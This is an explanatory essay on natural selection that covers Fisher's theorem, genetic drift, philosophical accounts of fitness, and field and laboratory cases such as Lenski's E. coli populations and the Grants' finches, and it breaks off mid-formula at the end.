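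Fisher's theorem counts only the change in mean fitness that comes from genes becoming more or less common, with the average effect of each gene held at its starting value. Many readers overlooked this restriction and, because a variance can't be negative, took the theorem to mean that populations always become fitter. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reports that in 1941 Fisher denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness as a whole.

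Gardner illustrates the difference with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make life worse for everyone. For example, suppose selfish individuals always leave one more offspring than selfless ones. When half the population is selfish, selfish individuals leave 4 offspring and selfless ones leave 3, an average of 3.5. The replicator rule raises the selfish share from 50% to about 57%. If nothing else changed, the average would rise to 3.57, as the theorem requires. But if each extra percentage point of selfish individuals costs everyone 0.02 offspring, the average falls to 3.43. Selection continues to favour selfishness until everyone is selfish and leaves 3 offspring, whereas everyone in a wholly selfless population would have left 4.

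Fisher allowed for such losses in his book. Grafen (2020) recounts in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that, ten pages after the theorem, Fisher wrote the total rate of change of mean fitness as *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*. *W* is the genetic variance in fitness, *D* is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, *M* is mean fitness, and *C* is a constant that sets how strongly crowding limits growth. Mean fitness can thus stay level for a long time even though selection constantly acts to raise it.

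Most mathematical geneticists now accept that the theorem is correct, but many doubt that such a partial result matters much. Price, who worked out Fisher's proof in 1972, was disappointed that it "does not say more". Grafen replies that showing that selection improves things requires separating its effect from everything else, and that Fisher's opponents offer no other way to do this. Still, what the theorem leaves out can matter more than the theorem itself for forecasting whether a population will thrive.

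Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured several of these parts in partridge pea, a wild plant that lives for one year. They planted seeds of known parentage near where three populations grow in Minnesota and Iowa, and counted how many seeds each one produced. The next year they planted the offspring among a new set of seeds from the parents' generation. Both groups grew in the same weather, so the experimenters could separate genetic change from the effect of a good or bad year.

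Selection raised mean fitness in nearly every case. At Grey Cloud Dunes in 2015, mean fitness rose from 2.02 to 2.19 seeds per seed planted. These gains were generally well below what the theorem predicted from the genetic variance. Shaw and colleagues attributed the shortfall partly to the lopsided distribution of fitness, since many seeds never produce a plant. Differences between years usually affected mean fitness more than selection did. The same Grey Cloud families averaged 2.02 seeds in 2015, 0.92 in 2016 and 4.41 in 2017. In three of the six comparisons between parents and offspring, the offspring had lower mean fitness, and families that did well one year often did badly the next.

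### One lucky draw against many small steps

Cumulative selection would save the bank-card thief thousands of tries, and it saves far more in longer searches. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters, counting spaces. Using 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. Someone who typed a billion random strings a second would need around 4 × 10^23 years to try that many, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

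Dawkins's program also began with a random string. It made many copies with occasional errors, picked the copy closest to the target, even if it was closer by only one letter, and copied that one. On its first run, it reached the whole line in 43 generations.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simpler version, where each copy differs from its parent in one random character and replaces the parent only if it matches the target better. When *k* characters are still wrong, a copy has a *k*/28 × 1/26 chance of being an improvement, so the next improvement takes 728/*k* copies on average. Summing from *k* = 28 down to *k* = 1 gives about 2,900 copies in total. The waiting times add because cumulative selection fixes one character at a time, whereas the odds against each character multiply in a single draw, which has to get all 28 right at once.

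The illustration is flawed, as Dawkins himself pointed out, because its target is fixed in advance. The program scores each string by how closely it matches a sentence he had already chosen, so a string with half its letters right gets half the full score even though it is still nonsense. In nature, there is no finished wing or eye to compare a half-formed one with. A variant spreads only if it helps its bearer at the time, as each of the 24 mutations did in Barnett's bacteria. The program therefore shows how much faster it is to accumulate changes than to get them all at once by chance, but it cannot show that a path of useful steps leads to any particular organ. If a structure needed 28 changes that were useless until all were in place, selection could not accumulate them.

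### Genetic drift

Dawkins's program also keeps the best string every time. Real populations often lose their best variants, because survival and reproduction depend partly on luck. Of two birds with identical beaks, one may leave four chicks and the other none. When such luck changes how common each variant is, the change is called *genetic drift*.

Luck can affect the covariance in the Price equation. If *w* is the number of offspring each bird actually left, and lightning kills most of the 12 mm birds, the covariance will be negative even though long beaks were an advantage. Gardner removes this effect by using the expected number of offspring instead.

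Drift matters most for a new mutation, which begins as a single copy. Suppose the mutation gives its carrier an advantage *s*, so that in a large population of constant size the carrier leaves 1 + *s* offspring on average. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, the chance that the carrier leaves no offspring and the mutation disappears in the first generation is e^(−(1 + *s*)), or about 36% for an advantage of 1%.

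In the 1920s, Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane worked out the chance *π* that the mutant's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives 1 − *π* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*π*). When *s* is small, the solution is close to *π* = 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, so it has to arise about 50 times on average before it spreads.

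*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that checked this rule, with 200,000 trials at each value of *s* in a population of 250,000. The results were close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for large ones, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The odds are also worse in species where luck has more effect on the number of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as 2*s* divided by the variance in that number. The variance is close to 1 in the simple case above.

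If a mutation escapes early loss, it spreads much as the replicator rule predicts. With a 1% advantage, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so mutants take about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

In a small population, chance remains important throughout. When every member carries a mutation, biologists say it has reached *fixation*. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the standard formula for organisms with one copy of each gene. When chance acts with the full strength one would expect from the head count *N*, the probability of fixation is (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)). A mutation with no effect on fitness has a probability of 1/*N*, because each of the *N* copies present at the start is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.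 The formula gives these chances for a single new mutation:

| Population size | No effect | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | about 4 in 100 billion |

A slightly harmful mutation is almost as likely as a slightly helpful one to take over a population of ten, but it has practically no chance in a population of a thousand. Drift overrides selection when the strength of selection, *s*, is below about 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. *N*ₑ is nearly always smaller than the actual number of individuals, partly because of how animals mate, so drift overrides weak selection in larger populations than the head count suggests.

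Joshi and colleagues also studied mutations that change the size of the population. A mutation might, for instance, make a microbe release a molecule that gathers nutrients for all its neighbours. In their model, a helpful mutation that enlarges the population while it is still rare can have a much better chance than 2*s*, because the growth makes room for more offspring in the generations when the mutant line is most likely to die out. The same growth raises that chance much less if it comes only after the mutation has become common.

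## Fitness, and whether survival of the fittest is an empty phrase

The bird example measured fitness by counting chicks, and the formulas for drift took the advantage *s* as given. Neither explains what makes one bird fitter than another. If "fitter" only means "left more chicks", a bird's fitness does not seem to explain why it left more.

### The charge of circularity

Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher, coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin later adopted it. Critics have long argued that it is empty, for these reasons:

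1. Biologists explain evolution by the principle that the fittest organisms survive and reproduce most.
2. By "the fittest", they mean the organisms that survive and reproduce most.
3. The principle therefore means only that the organisms that survive and reproduce most are the ones that survive and reproduce most.
4. That would be true whatever happened, so it cannot explain why one kind of organism replaced another.

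Biologists have often encouraged the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, who described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). One way to avoid the circularity is to define fitness by how well an organism suits its environment. On a definition based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, the fitter organism is the one whose traits better solve the "design problems" its environment presents. But a thicker coat may keep a wolf warm and also slow it down. The obvious way to decide whether the coat makes the wolf fitter overall is to see whether wolves with thicker coats leave more cubs, which makes the definition circular again.

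The best-known critic was the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be one that some possible observation could refute. In the 1970s he called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme", meaning that it was untestable but gave biologists detailed problems to work on and an idea of what a good solution would look like. In 1978 he changed his mind about its testability and wrote that he was "glad to have an opportunity to make a recantation". *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt 2010) reprints the passage. Popper still thought natural selection worked well as a research programme, but he now said that it could also be stated as a testable theory, and that this theory had exceptions, which a tautology cannot have. People who quote Popper against Darwin often leave out this change of mind, and even the Stanford Encyclopedia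 of Philosophy presents the untestable programme as his later view.

Genetic drift casts doubt on the second premise. A new mutation with a 1% advantage disappears by chance about 98% of the time, so biologists who call it advantageous cannot mean that its carriers are the ones that survived.

### Fitness as a propensity

Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) replaced the second premise. They argued that fitness is a *propensity*, a disposition to survive and reproduce in a particular environment. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and an animal can likewise be disposed to have many young but die without having any. In the simplest version of this definition, *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than *y*.

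Philosophers often test the idea on identical twins. Suppose the twins live the same way and are standing in the same field when lightning kills one of them. The other later has three children. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, the surviving twin would have been fitter, even though the only difference was where the lightning struck. On the propensity account, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. Biologists need this distinction between fitness and luck, because otherwise every case of drift would count as selection.

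The principle then becomes that if *x* is fitter than *y*, *x* will *probably* have more descendants. This still seems to be a tautology, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it isn't one, since the fitter organism can fail. A coin biased towards heads can also land tails, but saying that it will probably land heads more often adds nothing to saying that it is biased. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the principle is a necessary truth and argues that biologists can still use it in causal explanations.

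Sober's position fits what biologists test. They find out which traits raise an organism's chances, in which environment and by how much, rather than whether fitter things tend to do better. In Spiegelman's test tube, the resistant RNA multiplied faster than the ordinary kind when the inhibitor was present, but the result could have been the opposite. Biologists' explanations therefore have content that experiments can check, even if the phrase "survival of the fittest" is close to empty.

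The propensity account makes fitness harder to measure, because counting offspring does not directly reveal the probability of leaving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which biologists estimate from past generations that type *a* leaves seven offspring for every three left by type *b*, but then count equal numbers in the next generation. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and *a* was unlucky. Older counts may not settle the question, since luck could have produced those too. The encyclopedia concludes that biologists need some way to assess fitness other than counting offspring, such as studying how well each type copes with its surroundings.

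The difficulty is real in small populations, but the conclusion is too strong. Drift is weak in large populations, so a ratio of seven to three among 100,000 animals is almost certainly not luck. Luck also would not favour the same type in 20 separate populations. Counting can therefore establish that *a* is fitter, but explaining why requires looking at the animals and how they live.

### Why the average number of offspring is not enough

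When conditions change from year to year, the expected number of offspring is the wrong measure of fitness, though it is an obvious one if fitness is a matter of probabilities. The expected number is the average of the possible numbers of offspring, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a plant lives for one year and comes in two types. Type A leaves an average of 1.5 offspring every year. Type B leaves an average of 3 in good years and 0.6 in bad years, and good and bad years alternate. A grows faster because populations grow by multiplication, even though B's average over the two years is higher, at (3 + 0.6)/2 = 1.8. Over one good and one bad year, A multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and B by only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. B would grow as much at a steady yearly rate of √1.8, or about 1.34. This rate is B's *geometric mean*, and it is below A's 1.5.

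The table starts with 100 plants of each type and a good year, assuming there is room for all of them. The last column shows a different case, in which every year half the B plants land in good spots and half in bad spots.

| After year | A | B, good and bad years alternate | B, good and bad spots every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300 | 180 |
| 2 | 225 | 180 | 324 |
| 7 | 1,709 | 1,750 | 6,122 |
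| 10 | 5,767 | 1,890 | 35,705 |

When good and bad years alternate, A has about three times as many plants as B after ten years. But B is ahead after every good year through year seven, so a botanist who stopped counting then would wrongly conclude that B does better in the long run.

Year-to-year variation lowers long-term growth by roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. For B, that gives 1.8 − 1.44/3.6 = 1.4, close to the exact figure. Selection can therefore favour a steadier type with a lower average. In some desert plants, only some of the seeds germinate in the first wet season, which reduces the number of offspring in good years but leaves seeds in the ground if the first seedlings die.

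In the last column, B wins easily. Its average is still 1.8, but good and bad luck now balance out across the population within each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore mistaken to treat variation between places as equivalent to variation between years, at least for a large population whose seeds mix. The geneticist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that variation between individuals in the same generation is still a disadvantage, but one that shrinks as the population grows.

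Brandon responded to such cases in 1990 by subtracting a correction from the expected number of offspring:

*A*\*(*O*, *E*) = Σ *P*(*Q*)*Q* − *f*(*E*, *σ*²)

Here *A*\* is the fitness of organism *O* in environment *E*, *Q* is a possible number of offspring and *P*(*Q*) is its probability. The correction *f* depends on the variance *σ*² and on the pattern of variation. Beatty and Susan Finsen showed that the shape of the distribution can matter too, since two types with the same mean and variance may differ in how lopsided their offspring numbers are. In some populations with low average fitness, selection favours more variance. A biologist therefore has to work out the form of *f* for each case, which makes the formula more a template for defining fitness than a single definition.

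Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single formula in 2013. They consider every line of descent an organism might leave and follow each one into the indefinite future. In simplified notation, its fitness is

*F* = exp( lim (1/*t*) E[ln *φ*(*t*)] ), as *t* → ∞

where *φ*(*t*) is the number of descendants at time *t* and E is the average over all the possible lines. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into addition, so the formula picks out the long-term growth rate. For the plants in alternating years, it gives 1.5 for A and 1.34 for B.

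Pence and Ramsey's approach also distinguishes an organism that always leaves one offspring from one with an even chance of leaving none or two. Both leave one offspring on average. But the second organism's line has a 50% chance of ending in the first generation and about an 86% chance of ending by the tenth, and it is practically certain to die out eventually.

This definition makes fitness depend on an endless future. If every possible line eventually goes extinct, *F* is zero, and in populations that fluctuate wildly, *F* may have no definite value. It is also little use for predicting what will happen to the B plants by year seven. Organisms do have propensities to leave descendants, but one number probably can't summarise them for every purpose. Some philosophers would drop reproduction from the definition and measure fitness by persistence.

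### Is selection a cause or a statistical summary?

A plant of type B can have the same traits and the same average prospects in both versions of the example, but its type loses in one and wins in the other. The growth rate that predicts the result is therefore not a property of any single plant. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that fitness in biologists' equations differs from fitness in the everyday sense of being well suited to one's surroundings. They called fitness in the equations "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause".

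Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew reached a similar view in the same year. When someone tosses a hundred coins and gets 60 heads, each toss has its own physical causes, and no extra force called chance pushes the total above 50. They think "selection" and "drift" likewise describe the totals of individual deaths, which are caused by things like hawks, cold and hunger. In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) hold that models of selection and drift explain and predict changes in a population without identifying the causes of those changes. They therefore need to explain how a theory can explain events without naming their causes.

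Reisman and Forber (2005), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, answer with a test for causes. If changing *A* in a properly controlled experiment systematically changes *B*, then *A* is a cause of *B*. They point to a 1957 experiment in which Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky started some fruit-fly populations with 20 flies and others with about 4,000, all with the same mix of two chromosome types. About a year and a half later, the mix varied much more among the populations that had started small. Starting with fewer flies had increased drift, and this changed the pattern of evolution. Adding the inhibitor to Spiegelman's test tube likewise changed selection and led to a different pattern of evolution, so by this test both drift and selection are causes of evolution.

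Roberta Millstein also argued in 2006 that selection is a cause, one that operates at the level of the population. A fast wolf among equally fast wolves gains no advantage over them from its speed, however many deer it catches. Selection for speed requires that wolves differ in speed and that these differences affect how many cubs they leave.

A defender of the statistical view can accept all of these experiments and still argue that listing drift as a further cause counts the same causes twice. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky changed the number of founders, and the rest happened through the births and deaths of particular flies. An opponent can reply that people routinely say heating a sealed gas raises its pressure, although the molecules do all the pushing. The dispute is largely about whether a pattern in many small causes can itself be a cause, and more fly experiments seem unlikely to settle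 it. Hawks catch white pigeons on either view, so neither answer would make survival of the fittest circular.

### Selection of and selection for

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If every animal with one trait has the other, both are equally correlated with survival, so we cannot tell from differences in survival alone that selection favoured the pumping. A breeder could settle which trait is selected for by intending to breed for it, but nature has no intentions. A general law about which traits succeed could also settle it, but they thought there was none, because a trait that helps one organism may harm another.

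In 1984 Sober had used a child's toy to show how to separate such traits. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, divided by shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a small ball painted red would fall just as far. The toy has no intentions either, so a mind isn't needed to make one property matter and the other not.

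Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini knew of this example. They replied that one can find out which property matters in the toy by examining it, but that in biology each such discovery is a separate piece of natural history that no general theory supplies. This is partly right, since one cannot tell from the Price equation which beaks are best, but it is much weaker than their original objection. Biologists can still find out which property mattered in a particular case, just as doctors can find out what killed a particular patient without a general law about what kills people.

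Biologists can often separate the effects of different traits by experiment. In 1982, Malte Andersson studied long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya, whose males have tails about half a metre long. Long-tailed males might attract females because females prefer long tails, or because these males are healthier or hold better territories. Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued the pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails then attracted more nesting females, although their health and territories were the same as before.

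In 2010, Sacha Vignieri and colleagues tested the effect of a mouse's colour separately from its other traits by putting pale and dark plasticine mice on pale beach sand and on darker inland soil in Florida. Predators attacked fewer of the pale models on the sand and fewer of the dark models inland, so the advantage came from matching the ground. A test on the beach alone could not have shown this, because a pale mouse always matches the sand there.

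Blood can even be pumped without thumping, since surgeons have kept patients alive with mechanical pumps that move it in a steady stream. But all these experiments measure what a trait does now. To claim that selection for pumping produced the heart, or that the heart is *for* pumping, biologists also need evidence about past competition among ancestors with different hearts.

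## How organisms come to fit their niches, and when they do not

An organism's *niche* is the conditions and resources that allow its kind to maintain itself. A good fit to its niche does not prove that selection produced the fit, since a trait can arise for one reason and turn out to be useful for another. Biologists have better evidence of selection when they can predict a change from independent data, when separate populations change in the same way, or when they can measure how a trait affects survival.

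### Snails on a wave-swept rock

The marine snail *Littorina saxatilis* has two forms on Swedish shores. "Crab" snails live where crabs hunt and are large and wary, with thick shells and narrow openings. "Wave" snails live on exposed rock and are small and bold, with thin shells and wide openings that leave room for a large foot. In *Adaptation to dislodgement risk on wave-swept rocky shores*, Le Pennec, Butlin and colleagues (2017) put snails in a channel of water moving as fast as breaking waves and found that those from the wave environment were consistently harder to dislodge.

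In 1988 a bloom of toxic algae killed every snail on a skerry, a rocky islet about one metre by three. In 1992 Kerstin Johannesson moved roughly 700 Crab snails there from a shore about 300 metres away. Garcia Castillo, Barton and colleagues followed their descendants until 2021, about 58 generations, in *Predicting rapid adaptation in time from adaptation in space* (2024). They used the differences between Crab and Wave snails on other shores to predict how the shells and genes on the skerry would change.

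The predictions worked best for the shells. The snails became smaller, with thinner, smoother shells and wider openings, and by 2021 they differed little from the nearest Wave snails. Growing up on the skerry changes a snail's shell directly, so some of this change was not evolution. This direct effect explained all of the change in one measured trait and 15% to 50% in the others. The mismatch left after this effect reduced the transplanted snails' fitness by an estimated 4% to 60%, depending on the trait.

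Genes typical of Wave snails could also have become more common without selection, since a few Wave snails reach the skerry by accident. Garcia Castillo and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 arrived per generation. They simulated each of several hundred DNA positions 1,000 times, with migration and drift but no selection. Of the positions that differ strongly between Crab and Wave snails elsewhere, 14% ended up outside the range that covered 95% of the simulations, compared with 5% of control positions, the share expected by chance alone. Four inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome whose genes usually pass to offspring together, also changed more than the simulations predicted.

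The researchers could not predict which individual DNA positions would respond. They also studied only one skerry, although the two forms have evolved repeatedly in other places. The prediction was possible because the useful variants already existed, either in the founding snails or in their neighbours. It would be much harder to predict the response to a pollutant that no population of the species had been exposed to.

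### Twelve populations of bacteria

In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the biologist Richard Lenski (2017) describes an experiment with *E. coli* that, unlike the skerry case, was replicated. In 1988 he started 12 populations from nearly identical cells, so all the variation had to come from new mutations. Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their own descendants.

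In these competitions, fitness is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates in the same flask. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and two populations typically differed by only a few percent. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether fitness was approaching a limit. They compared two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, with *t* for the number of generations:

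- *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), which levels off at about 1.70
- *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, which rises more and more slowly but never levels off

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first curve predicts a gain of 1.3% and the second a gain of 3.9%. In more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, the average gain was 5.1%. This is strong evidence against a limit of 1.70, but it does not rule out a higher limit. Even the second curve reaches only about 2.25 after a million generations.

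*The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations, though fitter in this sense, produced fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew alone, partly because their cells had become larger.

The flasks contain citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot take it up when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask evolved the ability to eat it, and Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the liquid became visibly cloudier. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication put a citrate transporter gene next to a promoter, a sequence that switches on a neighbouring gene, and this promoter worked when oxygen was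 present. One copy of the new arrangement gave a related cell an advantage of only 1%, but extra copies made growth on citrate much faster, and the population became several times larger.

To find out whether this population had been lucky, the researchers revived 270 cell lines from different points in its history and let them evolve again. Seventeen new citrate users evolved from 13 of the lines, all from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made citrate use more likely to evolve, though it was still extremely rare.

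Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much the result depends on such history. Their group had obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for them directly. The two findings are compatible because direct selection can give cells more time to start growing on citrate. Blount's cells with a single copy took more than 60 hours to do so after the glucose ran out, but in Lenski's experiment the next transfer comes after 24 hours. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that a population had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition from other improvements weakened.

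None of the other 11 populations has evolved the ability since. The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan State University in 2025. According to Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025), it restarted there on 10 September at 82,000 generations, and the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November.

### Finches in a drought

Peter and Rosemary Grant tracked which medium ground finches lived and died on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. These birds prefer small seeds, which became scarce during a drought in 1977. Grant (2006) explains that only birds with large beaks could crack the large, hard seeds that remained. About 85% of the population died, according to LitCharts' *A Special Providence*, a study guide to Jonathan Weiner's book about the Grants. Large birds with deep beaks survived best. Beak depth changed by about 2.6% a year between 1976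 and 1978, calculated from the rate in *Fluctuating selection*.

The Grants used the breeders' formula, *R* = *h*²*S*, to predict the beak size of the survivors' offspring. Grant and Grant (1995), in *Predicting microevolutionary responses to directional selection on heritable variation*, note that researchers can seldom measure the offspring to check such a prediction. The Grants could do so on Daphne Major, and Peter Grant told PBS's *Natural Selection in Real Time* that the response was "almost identical to what we had predicted".

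The drought occurred naturally, so the Grants had no matched island without a drought for comparison. But they knew which seeds the birds ate and which beaks could open them. Heavy rain in 1983 then favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and birds with smaller beaks did better. Within a few years, average beak size was almost back to what it had been before the drought.

### Fitness landscapes and local peaks

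In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured possible combinations of genes as points on a map, with similar combinations close together and fitness as the height of the ground. Selection tends to move a population uphill on this *fitness landscape*. A *local peak* is a combination fitter than all its neighbours, though a higher peak may exist elsewhere.

Suppose all members of a population have genes *ab*, with a fitness of 1.00. *AB* would have a fitness of 1.10, but *Ab* and *aB* would each have only 0.95. The population is on a local peak, because either mutation is harmful without the other. By the drift formula, a single copy of one of these harmful mutations has about a 6% chance of taking over a population of ten, and about 5 chances in a million in a population of 100. A large population can also reach *AB* if the second mutation occurs in a cell or animal that carries the first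 before selection has removed the first. A change in the environment can also make *Ab* or *aB* harmless.

Wright's picture can make peaks look more isolated than they are. A real genome can change in millions of ways, so a population that cannot improve in one direction may still improve in another. Lenski's populations were still improving after 60,000 generations in a constant environment.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx, is a well-known case of poor design. On the left side, it runs from the brain down into the chest, passes under the aorta and goes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. In fish, the matching nerve takes a fairly direct path between the arteries that serve the gills. As the necks of land animals lengthened and the heart moved further from the head, an artery pulled the nerve down.

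Each small increase in neck length lengthened the nerve only slightly and did little harm. A shorter route would require the nerve or the artery to develop differently in the embryo. In fewer than 1% of people, the right laryngeal nerve does go straight to the larynx, but only because the artery that normally holds it down has formed abnormally. Selection therefore cannot easily shorten the nerve without also changing a major blood vessel.

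### By-products, constraints and neutral changes

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that biologists were too quick to treat every trait as an adaptation. Their main illustration was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Putting a dome on such arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between them. Artists filled the spandrels at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists made up another.

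Gould and Elisabeth Vrba later proposed the word *exaptation* for a trait that selection did not build for its present use. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm or served for display before any of them flew. Blount and colleagues describe citrate use as an exaptation too, because the transporter gene already worked in fermentation, which happens without oxygen.

Development can also restrict the variation available to selection. Nearly all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. Since seven is unlikely to be the best number for every kind of neck, the reason is probably that mutations that change the number also disrupt other parts of the embryo. If so, selection maintains the number by removing faulty embryos, not by fitting the neck to the animal's way of life.

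In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the *neutral theory*, which holds that most of the genetic changes that spread through a species have little or no effect on fitness. If a population carries *N* copies of a gene and each has a chance *u* of a neutral mutation per generation, *Nu* such mutations arise each generation. Each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over, so neutral changes replace one another at a rate of *Nu* × 1/*N* = *u* per generation. The population size cancels out, so biologists can use such changes as a rough clock. Kimura accepted that selection produces eyes and wings. His theory applies to DNA and proteins, and biologists use it as a baseline for what to expect there without selection.

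A mutation can spread rapidly without being useful. Alexa Morton, who managed Barrick's laboratory in Texas, noticed a mutation in one of the 12 populations that turns colonies red on a test plate. About one colony in a hundred was red at generation 80,000, and all 54 colonies were red 767 generations later. The mutation makes no difference to fitness in the flasks, so it must have spread because the cells that had it also carried a beneficial mutation.

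### Telling the explanations apart

Defenders of adaptationism, such as Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett, reply that by-products and drift cannot explain organs with many parts that work together. They also think that asking what a trait is for is a good way to make discoveries. The biologist Geoffrey Parker, for example, calculated how long a male dung fly should mate before leaving to look for another female. He predicted about 41 minutes, and the flies took about 36. A vague claim about usefulness could not have been tested this precisely.

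Gould and Lewontin were right that a plausible story is not evidence. The same is true of their alternatives, since someone who calls a trait a by-product also has to show what it is a by-product of. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Selection for the trait | Separate populations change in the same way, and altering the trait alone changes survival or reproduction |
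| Drift | Separate populations drift apart, and the changes stay within the range simulated without selection |
| By-product | The trait changes along with another trait, and altering it alone makes no difference |
| Exaptation | The trait is older than its present use |
| Developmental constraint | Breeders cannot change the trait, even with strong selection |

Breeding experiments with the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* showed that constraint can apply to one feature and not another. Breeders could make one eyespot on the wing larger while making its neighbour smaller, but they could not change the colours of the two spots in opposite directions.

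DNA provides further tests for selection. Several of the three-letter words in a gene can stand for the same building block of a protein. A *synonymous* mutation changes the word but not the protein, so it usually has little effect on fitness. If protein-changing mutations had equally little effect, they would accumulate as fast as synonymous ones, after adjusting for how many of each are possible. In the first 500 generations of the *E. coli* experiment, they accumulated more than ten times as fast, and the ratio has stayed above two. Lenski also reports that, in populations with normal mutation rates, over half of the protein-changing mutations were in 2% of the genes. The populations hardly ever shared exactly the same mutation, whereas they often would have if this concentration came from a few DNA positions that mutated very often.

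In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Regoes (2026) found even closer parallels in a virus that infects bacteria. Four separate populations evolved for 412 generations, and some independently evolved the same complete genome. Simulations of neutral evolution did not produce this much similarity. Under standard methods that assume neutrality, the similarity looked like the result of migration between the populations, although there was none.

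### Organisms that change their own niche

Organisms also alter the environments that select them, which biologists call *niche construction*. A beaver that dams a stream will live in a pond, where swimming well is an advantage. The citrate-eating bacteria also changed their flask. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that these bacteria released other carbon compounds. Cells that could not use citrate lived on those compounds and the glucose. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the cells that could not use citrate died out.

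John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argued in 2003 that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, alongside natural selection. Animals leave their descendants a changed environment as well as genes, and these changes can have a consistent direction. People who kept cattle, for example, created conditions in which adults who could digest milk did better, so genes for digesting it spread.

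Critics accept the examples but think ordinary selection already explains them. Selection produced dam-building, and once the dam exists, selection acts on beavers in ponds as it does on any other animal. Dawkins would also distinguish the dam, which helps spread the genes for building it, from changes an animal makes to its surroundings merely by living there.

In the Price equation, the selection term already includes a dam's effects, because the dam affects which traits go with high fitness. This supports the critics if a process must sort variants or change them in transmission to count as evolutionary. But a biologist cannot work out from the equation how the pond will change. In models by Laland and his colleagues, effects on the environment accumulate over generations, and a trait can keep evolving in its old direction for some time after outside conditions begin to favour the reverse.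 A forecast therefore has to model the environment along with the population, whether or not niche construction is called an evolutionary process.

### Why fit is never finished

A population can lag behind a changing environment indefinitely. Garcia Castillo and colleagues modelled each shell trait as moving towards a best value, *O*. In simplified notation, the average *x̄* changes in each generation by

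(*O* − *x̄*) × *G*/(*P* + *B*)

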